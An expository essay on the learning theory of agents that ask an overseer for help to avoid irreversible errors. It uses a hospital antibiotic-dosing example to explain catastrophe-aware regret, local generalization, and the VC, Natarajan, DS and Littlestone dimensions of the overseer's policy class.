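# Complexity of the Overseer's Decision Rule and Learning When to Defer

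## An agent that can ask before it acts

Learning when to defer is a problem in machine learning theory. An agent faces a long series of decisions, some of which can do irreparable harm, and it may ask an overseer, a trusted person or system, what to do. It cannot ask every time, because then the overseer might as well do the work alone. The agent therefore has to learn which cases it can handle and which it should hand over, without making the errors the overseer is there to prevent. Whether it can do so depends largely on how complex the overseer's decision rule is. The agent can infer a simple rule from a few answers, but if no pattern connects the overseer's decisions, earlier answers don't help with new cases.

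Suppose, as a running example, that a hospital lets an agent set doses of an antibiotic that the kidneys clear from the blood. For each patient, the agent orders either a full or a reduced dose. The full dose can poison a patient with failing kidneys, and the reduced dose can leave a dangerous infection untreated in a patient with healthy ones. A physician is on call to answer the agent's questions. In the simplest version, she decides by a single kidney score from 0 to 100, choosing the reduced dose below 50 and the full dose at 50 or above. The agent does not know this cut-off.

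### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms with a mathematical guarantee try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. This is reasonable when good results later can make up for bad ones now. But Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that no amount of careful driving undoes a fatal crash. They use *catastrophe* for any error that the agent cannot make up for, such as a single lethal dose.

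Their "Heaven or Hell" example illustrates the difficulty with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell from observation beforehand which is which. Either action may lead to Heaven, so the agent cannot ignore either, but it cannot safely try either one.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes nearly the same trap using a pair of environments. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 in every round, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 from then on, whatever the agent does. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Before its first move the agent has the same information in both environments, so it must choose with the same probabilities in both. If it picks b with probability p, it enters the zero-reward state with probability p in the first environment and 1 − p in the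 second, and at least one of these probabilities is one half or more. More computing power would not help, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the two environments.

Theorists have mostly assumed this difficulty away. Some periodically return the agent to its starting point, and others assume it can always get from any state to any other. Less obviously, some avoid the difficulty by judging the agent only on how well it does from the state it has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because all its actions there are equally bad. Algorithms that meet such standards for broad classes of environments keep exploring at random, and Kosoy observes that they end up in every trap they encounter.

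Designers can also give the agent safety knowledge in advance, as a list of forbidden actions or a policy they know to be safe. This works when someone can write the knowledge down. But much of what a physician knows is hard to formalize, and it may be easier for the agent to ask her than for designers to program in what she knows. Training in a simulator has a similar limit, because an agent that handles a wide enough range of cases will eventually encounter a patient unlike any in the simulator.

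### The overseer's rule as an unknown policy

In Heaven or Hell, the agent can learn everything it needs from a single question. A hospital is harder because each patient differs from the last, and the agent has to apply an answer about one patient to another.

A *policy* is a function that assigns an action to each situation. The physician's decision rule is a policy that takes a kidney score and returns a dose. A *query* is one request to the overseer, and the answer is the action she would take in that case. She does not give her reasons or estimate the danger. Papers in this field also call the overseer a mentor or an advisor.

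The *policy class* is the set of policies that the agent treats as possible descriptions of the overseer. In the simplest dosing problem, it contains one policy for each possible cut-off. Suppose the physician reduces the dose for a patient with a score of 43. Her cut-off must then be above 43, so the agent does not need to ask about a patient who scores 40. The agent can infer this only because every policy in the class is a cut-off rule. If the class contained every conceivable rule, the agent would learn from the same answer only what to do at 43.

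The problem is *realizable* if some policy in the class agrees with the overseer in every case. This holds if the physician uses a cut-off on the kidney score and the class contains all such cut-offs. If she makes an exception for children, no cut-off reproduces her decisions, and the agent may confidently discard the wrong policies. Its designers can enlarge the class to include exceptions, but each answer then eliminates a smaller share of the remaining policies. A problem can also be realizable when the physician is mediocre, in which case the agent will learn to make the same mediocre decisions.

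### Doing as well as the overseer while asking less

Plaut and colleagues require that, over a run of T cases, the agent's performance should approach the overseer's and the share of cases in which it asks should fall towards zero as T grows. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, because an agent can copy the physician perfectly by always asking, or it can never ask and be dangerous from the first day.

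The second demand means that the number of queries must be *sublinear* in T, meaning it grows more slowly than T. An agent that asked in √T cases would ask 100 questions in 10,000 cases and 1,000 in a million, so it would keep asking, but less and less often.

The yardstick for the first demand is *regret*, the gap between the overseer's performance and the agent's over the whole run. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in situation s, and let π be the overseer's policy. The agent meets situations s₁, s₂ and so on and takes actions a₁, a₂ and so on. The overseer, starting from the same point and acting alone, would have met situations u₁, u₂ and so on. Then

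Regret(T) = E[ Σ r(uₜ, π(uₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where both sums run over all T steps and E stands for the average over chance. Because each side is judged on its own situations, the definition does not excuse an agent that has worked its way into a bad position. If the overseer goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, with rewards of 1 and 0 there, the regret is T − 1, almost the largest possible.

For ordinary tasks, sublinear regret is enough. If an agent that recommends films has a regret of √T after T recommendations, it falls short of its overseer by 100 films in 10,000 and by 1,000 in a million. The total keeps rising, but the average loss per film approaches zero. If each mistake were a lethal dose instead of a poor film recommendation, the same guarantee would allow 1,000 deaths in a million decisions.

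For safety, then, the total has to vanish and not merely the average. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build this into the objective. They write μₜ(s, a) for the chance of getting through step t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these numbers, and regret becomes the difference between two products:

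Regret(T) = Π μₜ(sₜ, π(sₜ)) − Π μₜ(sₜ, aₜ).

They require the expected value of this quantity to go to zero as T grows. The table below shows how much stricter that is. In each row, the risk per case goes to zero as the run gets longer, and the last two columns give the chance of at least one catastrophe.

| Risk in each case | Run of 10,000 cases | Run of 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | almost certain | almost certain |
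| 1/T | about 63% | about 63% |
| 1/(T√T) | about 1% | about 0.1% |

The total danger disappears only in the last row, and it does so across runs of increasing planned length. Within a single run, the chance that something has already gone wrong never falls. An agent due to treat a million patients has to be more cautious with its very first patient than an agent due to treat a thousand, so its designers must set its caution according to the planned number of patients.

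All of this measures the agent against its overseer, so if the physician herself is nearly certain to kill somebody in the long run, an equally lethal agent has almost no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this and conclude that, where no overseer is almost always safe, it may be better not to use such an agent at all.

### What an answer reveals about similar cases

The agent in these models never sees μ. A hospital can record whether a patient died, but not that the dose carried a 2% risk, so the agent has only the overseer's answers to learn from. These answers are not enough without a further assumption, because if every departure from the physician's choice were fatal, the agent could not make even one mistake without killing a patient.

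The further assumption is *local generalization*: the overseer's action in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. Describe each case by a list of numbers, so that two cases s and s′ lie at a distance ‖s − s′‖ from each other. There must then be some constant L such that, at every step and for every pair of cases,

|μₜ(s, π(s)) − μₜ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

The first term is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in case s when the agent takes the action the overseer would take there. The second is the chance, also in s, when the agent takes the action the overseer would take in s′. The two differ by at most L times the distance between s and s′.

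Suppose L = 0.001 per point of kidney score, and the physician has ordered a reduced dose for a patient who scores 48. The physician would give the next patient, who scores 51, the full dose. An agent that repeats the earlier answer therefore makes a mistake, but it lowers this patient's chance of escaping catastrophe by at most 0.003. Repeating it for a patient who scores 90 could lower that chance by as much as 0.042. The physician's decision can change abruptly at the cut-off, as long as the danger changes gradually.

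Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption with an example from radiology. Two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, probably carry a similar risk of cancer if they are alike in density, location and other respects. If the risk in fact jumps above 3 mm, they argue, the two cases are not similar, and a better description would place them far apart.

That reply saves the assumption but makes the description harder to get right. Somebody, or some learning process, has to know which small differences matter, and in medicine people have sometimes learned this from patients being harmed or killed. The agent's task is easier because it doesn't need to know L or have the full description. It only has to tell how far the present case is from the nearest relevant case it has asked about. Even so, Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm needs those distances to be exactly right, and that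 reliably detecting unfamiliar cases is still a major open problem.

Local generalization limits how much harm each mistake can do, provided the agent asks whenever a case is unfamiliar, but it doesn't limit how many mistakes the agent makes. Many small risks can add up to a large one, so the agent has to work out the overseer's rule to keep the number of mistakes down.

### From apprentices to guarantees

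The practice of asking is older than the theory. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the name "ask for help" comes from Clouse (1996), *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. One version of the learner spread its requests evenly over training. Another asked when its estimates of the available actions were too close to show a clear favourite. The second rule works poorly in a maze, where a wrong turn adds only a few steps, so the estimates stay close and the learner keeps asking however much it knows.

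*Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture* (Rosenstein and Barto, 2002) instead gave the learner more independence in familiar situations. In one experiment, a program learned to steer a simulated ship through a current, with a simple controller as its supervisor. The controller always headed straight for the goal and took 1,111 seconds, against a best possible time of about 537. It was slow but reliable, and with its help the ship reached the goal on the first attempt. The learner gained control in regions it visited often and gradually lost it again in those it seldom visited. This method resembles the later algorithms, but it came with no proof that the learner would stay safe.

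Kosoy appears to have proved the first regret bound for an agent that asks for help in an environment with traps and no resets. The proof assumes a finite number of situations, a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and an advisor who never enters a trap. The result depends largely on finiteness. If there were only 500 kinds of patient, an agent could eventually ask about each of them once, and it would hardly matter how the physician decided.

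Real patients' situations do not repeat like that. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore allowed infinitely many situations, and proved that if the overseer's policy comes from a simple enough class, an agent can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the overseer while asking for help less and less often. They left open whether the agent could also earn high rewards when its actions permanently change what it faces next. Plaut and colleagues showed that it can, under similar conditions, in the 2025 paper, which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

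Both results depend on what counts as "simple enough". A cut-off on one number surely qualifies. But the physician might move her cut-off with the patient's age, weigh a dozen test results together, make exceptions for certain combinations of drugs, or, at the extreme, decide each patient's case separately with no general rule. Learning theorists measure the range of possible rules with three related numbers, the VC, Natarajan and Littlestone dimensions of the policy class. One can use these to ask exactly how complicated the physician's rule can be before an agent can no longer learn it safely.

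## VC, Natarajan and Littlestone dimension

All three dimensions measure how many cases a policy class can fit for every possible pattern of answers from the physician. VC dimension applies when there are two actions and the set of cases is fixed in advance. Natarajan dimension extends it to more than two actions. Littlestone dimension applies when an opponent picks each case after seeing the previous answer.

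### VC dimension

With two actions, there are 2^m ways to assign actions to m cases. Learning theorists call each assignment a labelling. A class *shatters* a set of cases if it contains a policy for every possible labelling of them. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. VC stands for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, Soviet mathematicians who developed the theory from the 1960s on. To show that the dimension is d, one finds a single set of d cases that the class shatters and proves that the class shatters no set of d + 1 cases.

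The physician's rule is a cut-off on the kidney score. For a patient who scores 48, a cut-off of 40 gives the full dose and a cut-off of 50 gives the reduced dose, so the class of cut-offs shatters this one case. It cannot shatter two cases because, with scores of 48 and 60 for example, no cut-off gives the full dose at 48 and the reduced dose at 60. The VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many cut-offs.

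Suppose instead that she gives the full dose only when some blood level lies within a normal range, and the agent knows neither end of the range. For any two levels, a range can include both, neither, or either one alone. But no range can include the lowest and highest of three levels and leave out the middle one, so intervals have VC dimension 2.

She might also weigh n test results together, adding them up with some set of weights and giving the full dose if the total reaches a threshold. Geometrically, a flat boundary cuts the space of patients into two half-spaces. The VC dimension of this class is n + 1, and Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, proves it in two steps:

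- **The class shatters some set of n + 1 patients.** One patient has results of 0 throughout, and each of the other n has a single result of 1, on a different test. Each of these n patients depends on a weight that affects nobody else in the set, and a small constant in every total settles the dose for the patient with only zeros.
- **It shatters no set of n + 2.** Measure each patient's total from the threshold. For any n + 2 patients, linear algebra supplies multipliers, some positive and some negative, that make the totals cancel to exactly zero whatever weights the physician uses. Now ask for the full dose wherever the multiplier is positive and the reduced dose wherever it is negative. No product of multiplier and total is then below zero, and at least one is above it, so they cannot cancel.

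With a dozen test results, the dimension is 13.

A physician could instead use a checklist. She chooses any subset of n yes/no items as her list and gives the full dose only to patients who pass every item on it. This rule is a monotone conjunction. Suppose n patients each fail exactly one item, and no two fail the same one. A patient gets the full dose unless the failed item is on the list, so the physician can produce any pattern of doses by choosing her list. The class therefore shatters these n patients. It cannot shatter n + 1 patients, because that would take 2^(n+1) policies and there are only 2^n lists. By the same argument, a class of M policies has VC dimension at most log₂ M.

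In most of these examples, the dimension equals the number of quantities the physician can adjust. This is a useful rule of thumb, but *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives an exception. A rule that chooses its action by whether sin(θx) is positive has one adjustable number, θ, but infinite VC dimension. For any labelling of a suitable set of points, some large θ makes the wave oscillate fast enough to match it.

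### How many answers an agent needs

Suppose patients arrive independently from one fixed population, and the agent sees the physician's answers for m of them and must predict her answers for new ones. If the class shatters some set of 2m cases, the population might consist of just those cases. The agent has then seen at most half of them, and every pattern of answers on the rest is still possible. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that for any learning method, there is a population and a physician in the class for which, with probability at least 1/7, the method is wrong in at least 1/8 of cases. If the VC dimension is infinite, such a set exists for every m, so no fixed number of answers is enough.

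If the dimension d is finite, the number of labellings that the class can produce stops doubling with each new case once m exceeds d. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, it is then at most about (em/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718. For example, 20 patients with different scores can be labelled in 1,048,576 ways, but cut-offs produce only 21 of these labellings and intervals only 211. With so few labellings available, a policy that matches the physician on many past patients is unlikely to have done so by luck.

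The number of answers that the agent needs depends on two tolerances. Let ε be the share of new cases in which it may be wrong, and δ the probability that it happens to see an unrepresentative sample and does worse than that. If the problem is realizable, the best learning method needs a number of answers of the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

If no policy in the class matches the physician exactly, the agent can only try to come within ε of the best policy available. It then needs a number of the order of

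(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

When ε is 1%, the square multiplies the number of observations needed by about a hundred. In a realizable problem, a single disagreement with the physician rules a policy out. In other problems, every policy disagrees with her sometimes, so the agent has to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 11%, which takes many more observations.

For cut-offs, one can calculate the realizable figure directly. After m answers, the agent knows the highest score that got the reduced dose and the lowest that got the full dose, and it can go wrong only between the two. Its error rate is at most ε if at least one past patient fell in the slice just below the true cut-off and at least one in the slice just above, where each slice holds a share ε of the population. All m patients miss a given slice with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With two slices, the agent fails with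 probability at most 2e^(−εm). For δ = 5%, 369 answers are enough when ε = 1%, and about 3.7 million when ε is one in a million.

Richer classes take more answers to learn. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) proves a bound with an explicit constant, which is 9.64 (d + ln(2/δ))/ε for two actions. For the physician who weighs a dozen test results, with the same tolerances, this gives about 16,000 answers. The bound has to hold for every class of that dimension and every population, so a real agent may well need fewer.

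The step from ε to ε² is gradual, as *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes. If the best policy in a two-action class is wrong in a share L* of cases, an agent with n answers does worse than that policy by about √(L*d/n) + d/n. Suppose the physician follows a cut-off except for one patient in a thousand. To come within 1% of the best cut-off, the agent needs about 100d answers because of the second term and only 10d because of the first. Rare exceptions therefore add little to the number of answers needed at that level of accuracy, though they matter more as ε shrinks.

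### Littlestone dimension

The mix of patients can change because of an epidemic, a new ward or the agent's own decisions. *Agnostic Online Learning*, by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, describes the worst case, which Nick Littlestone analysed in 1988. An imagined opponent, called the *adversary*, picks each case after seeing everything the agent has done so far. In each round, the agent sees the case, predicts the physician's answer and then learns what it was. The adversary tries to force as many wrong predictions as possible, but the physician's answers must all fit a single policy in the class.

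The adversary can plan its attack with a *mistake tree*. Each branching point is a case, and its two branches are the two possible answers. The tree below is for a kidney score that takes only the values 25, 50 and 75.

```
score 50 ─┬─ reduced → score 75 ─┬─ reduced → cut-off above 75
          │                      └─ full    → cut-off from 51 to 75
          │
          └─ full    → score 25 ─┬─ reduced → cut-off from 26 to 50
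                                 └─ full    → cut-off of 25 or below
```

The adversary starts with a patient who scores 50. If the agent predicts the full dose, the physician chooses the reduced dose and the next patient scores 75. If the agent predicts the reduced dose, the physician chooses the full dose and the next patient scores 25. For this second patient, the adversary again makes the physician's answer the opposite of the agent's prediction. The agent has now made two mistakes in two rounds, yet a single fixed cut-off is consistent with both answers. If the agent is deterministic, the adversary can foresee its predictions, trace the whole path through the tree beforehand and choose a physician whose cut-off lies at the end of that path.

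A class shatters a mistake tree if every path through the tree fits some policy in the class. The *Littlestone dimension* is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters, counting only trees whose paths all have the same length. It is never smaller than the VC dimension, because any set of cases that the class shatters can be arranged as a shattered tree with one case at each level. It can be much larger, because the next case in a tree may depend on earlier answers.

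Cut-offs on the real line are the standard example of a class with VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. Let the score be any real number from 0 to 100. The adversary begins at 50, goes on to 25 or 75, and always picks the midpoint of the range in which the cut-off may still lie. This is a binary search in which the agent guesses wrong every time. After ten mistakes the range is about 0.1 points wide and after twenty about 0.0001, but it always contains more numbers. The adversary can therefore force any number of mistakes, which is why the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

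The search ends if the scores lie on a grid. N possible scores give N + 1 distinct policies, one for each position of the cut-off below, between or above them. As long as at least 2^k policies remain possible, the adversary can pick a score that leaves at least 2^(k−1) of them whichever way the physician answers, so it can force k more mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is the largest k for which 2^k ≤ N + 1, or the integer part of log₂(N + 1). This is 9 for 1,000 scores and 19 for 1,000,000. It is 6 if the laboratory reports the kidney score in whole numbers from 0 to 100.

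The adversary cannot do better than this, because no class of M policies has a Littlestone dimension above log₂ M. A tree of depth k has 2^k paths. Any two paths split at some case, where the correct dose is reduced on one and full on the other, so no policy fits both, and the class must contain at least 2^k policies. An agent can stay within the bound by predicting whatever most of the remaining policies prescribe, since each mistake then eliminates at least half of them.

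### Littlestone's optimal learner

Littlestone found a better method, the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which compares dimensions instead of counting policies. It keeps all the policies that fit the answers so far. When a new case arrives, it splits them by whether they prescribe the full or the reduced dose, computes the Littlestone dimension of each group, and predicts the action whose group has the larger dimension.

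Suppose the remaining policies have dimension d. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the present case would then give a tree of depth d + 1. At least one group must therefore have dimension d − 1 or less. If the agent is wrong, it keeps the group with the smaller dimension, or one of the two if they are equal, and in either case that group's dimension is less than d. Each mistake thus lowers the dimension by at least one, so the agent makes at most d mistakes, however long it runs.

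The Littlestone dimension can give a much smaller mistake bound than counting policies. For example, if exactly one of a hospital's million patients has an allergy that makes the physician reduce the dose, there are a million possible policies, one for each patient who might have the allergy, and the counting bound allows 19 mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is 1. The algorithm predicts the full dose for everyone until its first mistake, which identifies the patient with the allergy.

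The Littlestone dimension d is exactly the number of mistakes an adversary can force the best deterministic agent to make. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* that this is unusual, since most dimensions in learning theory determine the quantity they characterize only up to a constant factor. They also give the exact expected number of mistakes for agents that choose at random. It is half the average length of a random path through a tree, using the tree where this average is largest, whereas the deterministic case uses the tree's depth. Ben-David and colleagues show that randomizing cuts the expected number of mistakes by at most half, so a randomized agent still has no finite mistake bound when the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

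Like cut-offs, intervals and half-spaces have infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can vary only one end of the interval, or only one test result, which reduces the problem to finding a cut-off on a line. Checklists have finite Littlestone dimension because there are only 2^n of them. The dimension is at most log₂(2^n) = n and at least their VC dimension, which is also n, so it is exactly n.

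| Policy class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on a grid of N scores | 1 | integer part of log₂(N + 1) |
| Cut-offs on the real line | 1 | infinite |
| Intervals | 2 | infinite |
| Half-spaces in n dimensions | n + 1 | infinite |
| Checklists from n items | n | n |

### Between independent draws and an adversary

By the adversary's standard, then, no agent can learn even a single cut-off on a continuous scale. This standard seems too harsh for a hospital. To keep the agent uncertain, the adversary has to supply a patient at the exact midpoint of an ever narrower range. After twenty rounds, it has to place the score to within a ten-thousandth of a point, which is less than the measurement error of a kidney test. *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries*, or *Online Learning* (2011) for short, proposed studying such situations by adding small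 random noise to the adversary's choices.

Theorists now usually work with *smooth inputs*. In each round the adversary picks a probability distribution, and chance picks the case from it. The adversary may take everything that has happened into account, but it must not concentrate the distribution too much. The limit refers to a fixed baseline distribution, such as the uniform one. A distribution D is σ-smooth, for a number σ between 0 and 1, if

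D(X) ≤ U(X)/σ for every set of cases X,

where U(X) is the probability of X under the baseline. If σ = 1, the adversary has to use the baseline itself, which amounts to independent draws. As σ approaches 0, it gains the freedom of a full adversary.

Suppose the baseline spreads scores evenly from 0 to 100 and σ = 0.1. The adversary can crowd all its patients into a band 10 points wide but no narrower. Once the agent has narrowed the cut-off to a range of 0.1 points, at most 1% of new patients can fall inside it. Outside that range the agent already knows the answer, so the binary search soon stops producing mistakes.

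VC dimension is again enough, even though the adversary adapts. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) established guarantees for this case that depend only on the VC dimension and σ. For realizable problems, Plaut and colleagues prove a mistake bound of order d log T + 1/σ over T cases. For non-realizable problems, the measure is how many more mistakes the agent makes than the best policy in the class. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) bounds this excess for smooth inputs, and Ben-David and colleagues bound it for a full adversary, provided the agent randomizes. The table omits constant factors, δ and, in the last row, a logarithm of T.

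| How cases arrive | What d stands for | Realizable | Not realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | VC dimension | d/ε answers for an error rate of ε | d/ε² answers to come within ε of the best policy |
| Smooth inputs | VC dimension | d log T + 1/σ mistakes | √(T d log(T/σ)) extra mistakes |
| Full adversary | Littlestone dimension | d mistakes | √(dT) extra mistakes |

The smoothness assumption can fail. If an outbreak brings in thousands of nearly identical patients, σ may have to be tiny, which makes 1/σ large and the guarantee weak. How well the assumption holds also depends on the baseline, which has to give some weight to every kind of patient who might turn up.

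Safe learning can still be possible when the Littlestone dimension is infinite. The adversary can then force endless mistakes, but under local generalization a mistake does little harm if it is very close to a case the agent has already asked about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell found that an agent can avoid catastrophe against a full adversary for at least some classes with finite VC dimension and infinite Littlestone dimension. They left open whether it can do so for all such classes.

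### More than two actions

Physicians usually have more than two options. Suppose the agent proposes a full dose and the physician can refuse, reduce or approve it. She refuses if the kidney score is below a lower cut-off, approves if it is at or above a higher one, and reduces the dose in between.

With three possible verdicts, two patients have nine possible patterns of verdicts, and a class may be hard to learn without producing all nine, so shattering needs a new definition. Natarajan proposed one in the late 1980s that considers only two of the available actions for each case. A class shatters a set of cases in this sense if one can pick two different actions for each case so that, for every way of choosing one action from each pair, some policy in the class prescribes all the chosen actions. The pair may differ from case to case. The *Natarajan dimension* is the size of the largest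 shattered set, and with only two actions it equals the VC dimension.

For the physician with three verdicts it is 2. Take patients who score 30 and 60. For the first, let the two options be refuse and reduce, and for the second, reduce and approve. Suitable cut-offs produce all four combinations:

| Verdict at 30 | Verdict at 60 | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | reduce | 45 | 70 |
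| refuse | approve | 45 | 50 |
| reduce | reduce | 20 | 70 |
| reduce | approve | 20 | 50 |

Three patients are too many, because they would require four different verdicts and the physician has only three. A patient with a higher score never gets a stricter verdict than one with a lower score. For all combinations to be possible, each patient's milder option can therefore be no milder than the stricter option for the patient with the next higher score. The three milder options must then get milder as the score rises, and the lowest-scoring patient also needs an option stricter than all of them. By the same argument, k ordered verdicts with k − 1 cut-offs have Natarajan dimension k − 1.

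With a finite number of actions, an agent can learn a class from independent draws exactly when the class's Natarajan dimension is finite. The number of answers it needs also grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, so the guarantee disappears if the actions are unlimited, as they might be when the physician writes out a treatment plan instead of choosing from a menu. Learning can still be easy with unlimited actions if, for example, she gives every patient the same plan, because one answer reveals it. But a class can be complicated in ways that the Natarajan dimension, which is based on two-way choices, does not measure.

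For example, a physician treats two patients with drugs A, B and C, giving the second patient either the same drug as the first or the next one in the rotation A, B, C, A. This allows six policies, which are AA, AB, BB, BC, CC and CA. To shatter both patients in Natarajan's sense, the class would need two drugs for the first patient that can each be paired with the same two drugs for the second. But A pairs with A and B, B with B and C, and C with C and A, so any two choices for the first patient have only one drug for the second in common. The Natarajan dimension is therefore 1, yet knowing which drug either patient receives still leaves two possibilities for the other.

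Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz introduced a dimension in 2014 that does detect this. Given a set of d cases, each policy corresponds to the list of actions it prescribes for them. The set meets their condition if the class contains a finite collection of these lists in which every list has, for each case, a neighbour that differs from it only in that case. The *DS dimension* is the largest d for which some set of d cases meets the condition. In the example, AA has the neighbour AB, which changes the second drug, and CA, which changes the first. The other five policies also have a neighbour for each drug, so the DS dimension is 2. In general, the DS dimension is never smaller than the Natarajan dimension, and with two actions both equal the VC dimension.

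When actions are unlimited, the gap between the two can be infinite. Brukhim and four co-authors proved in 2022 that an agent can learn a class from independent draws exactly when its DS dimension is finite. They also constructed classes with Natarajan dimension 1 that no agent can learn. Natarajan's measure seemed to have lost its importance, until Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, subtitled "Natarajan Dimension Strikes Back", showed that both matter. If the problem need not be realizable, the number of answers is at most of the order of

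Nat/ε² + DS^1.5/ε,

apart from logarithmic factors and δ.

The bound has two terms because their algorithm has two steps. It first lists a few candidate actions for each case, and the list almost always includes the right action whenever the best policy would have chosen it. The number of examples this step needs depends on the DS dimension. The algorithm then learns to choose among the candidates, and because there are only a few, the number of examples needed depends on the Natarajan dimension. Pabbaraju has since lowered DS^1.5 to DS, which is the best possible.

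If the Natarajan dimension is 2, the DS dimension is 50 and ε is 10%, finding the candidates takes about 500 answers and choosing among them takes about 200. If ε is 1%, finding them takes about 5,000 and choosing among them about 20,000. Li and colleagues proved, and checked by computer, that the Natarajan term shrinks in proportion to the error rate of the best policy, so the balance also depends on how well the class fits the overseer. If the overseer's rule is in the class, that error rate is zero and only the DS term remains.

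A single dimension is enough against a full adversary, however many actions there are. The *multiclass Littlestone dimension* uses the same mistake trees, except that the two branches at each case may be labelled with any two different actions. Littlestone's algorithm still works, with one group of policies for each action, and the counting bound still holds. On a grid of 1,000 scores, the physician with two cut-offs has 501,501 policies to choose from, so the adversary can force at most 18 mistakes. On the real line, the adversary can again force any number of mistakes.

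Plaut and colleagues note that the multiclass dimensions generally do not work for smooth inputs, so they train a separate two-action learner for each action, which predicts only whether the overseer would choose it. For the three verdicts, "refuse or not" and "approve or not" are cut-offs with VC dimension 1, and "reduce or not" is an interval with VC dimension 2. If all three learners are right, the agent knows the verdict, so its mistakes are at most the sum of theirs. This lets the analysis use VC dimension, but each additional action adds a term to the bound on mistakes.

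## What exactly has to be simple

VC, Natarajan and Littlestone dimension all measure the complexity of a class of policies. But someone who calls a physician's judgement simple may mean that her own rule is short, or that it is easy to tell which cases she would want to see. Her judgement can be simple in one of these senses and complicated in another.

### A class of rules and a single rule

Suppose the physician follows a 400-page dosing protocol and the agent has a copy. The policy class contains only one policy, which cannot give both doses for the same patient. The class therefore does not shatter even one case, its VC and Littlestone dimensions are both 0, and the agent never needs to ask her for a dose. If the agent knows only that she uses one of 1,000 such protocols, both dimensions are at most 9, however long the protocols are.

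Now suppose she gives every patient the reduced dose. Few rules are simpler, but an agent that allows for every possible policy cannot generalize from her answers, even after a hundred identical ones.

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) defends VC dimension as a measure of simplicity because it does not depend on how the policies are described. A dosing boundary can look smooth on one scale and jagged on another, and the same rule can be written with more or fewer parameters, but these differences in description do not change which sets of cases a class of policies shatters.

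The agent needs a small class that contains the overseer and that somebody can name before the learning starts. After 200 answers, anyone can write down a policy that matches all 200 and gives everyone else a random dose. The class that contains only this policy has dimension 0, but it doesn't help the agent predict the overseer's answer for patient 201, because whoever wrote down the policy chose it to fit the answers already given. Philosophers have discussed a version of this puzzle as the "subfamily problem", and Sterkenburg attributes it to a misunderstanding of what the guarantees cover.

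Even when the policy class is fixed in advance, the theory covers only part of the risk. A learned policy can do badly because it falls short of the best policy in the class, or because that best policy is itself poor. A low-dimensional class limits the shortfall. Whether the class contains a good policy depends on the medicine, and a smaller class is more likely to exclude the physician's decision rule.

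### A list of classes

Designers who cannot settle on one class can give the agent a list that runs from simple to complex. *Structural risk minimization*, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, is a method for choosing among the classes on such a list. Let class n contain the rules that weigh the first n test results against a threshold, so that its VC dimension is n + 1. The designers also give each class a weight w(n), such as 2^(−n), and the weights must add up to at most 1. After m answers, the agent picks the policy with the smallest value of

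(share of the answers that the policy fails to match) + c √[(VC(n) + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m].

Here n is the first class on the list that contains the policy, VC(n) is that class's VC dimension, and c is a constant. The square root is a penalty for complexity that shrinks as answers accumulate. Suppose the best rule using one test fails to match 8% of the answers and the best rule using twelve tests fails to match 3%. With c = 1 and δ = 5%, the sums are as follows.

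| Answers | One test | Twelve tests | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% + 7.5% = 15.5% | 3% + 15.6% = 18.6% | one test |
| 10,000 | 8% + 2.4% = 10.4% | 3% + 4.9% = 7.9% | twelve tests |

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's error rate on new patients exceeds that of the best policy on the whole list by at most twice the penalty for the class that contains the best one. The bound therefore depends on the complexity of the smallest class that contains the truth, plus a small term for that class's position on the list. Statisticians call this an oracle bound because only an oracle could tell the designers beforehand which class that will be, so the designers cannot say in advance how many answers the agent will need.

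After choosing a policy, the agent does learn an upper limit on that policy's error rate. The limit is the sum the agent minimized, and it again holds with probability 1 − δ. This works for moderate error rates, but with the penalty in the example, certifying a rate of one in a million would require more than five trillion answers.

The order of the list matters too. If the physician relies mostly on the twelfth test, the eleven tests before it make the agent's task harder, and the theory doesn't show how to choose a better order. A list also can't cover every policy when there are infinitely many possible situations. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) cites a theorem by Benedek and Itai that an agent can learn a class in this weaker sense exactly when the class can be split into a sequence of classes, each with finite VC dimension. The class of all policies can't be split this way.

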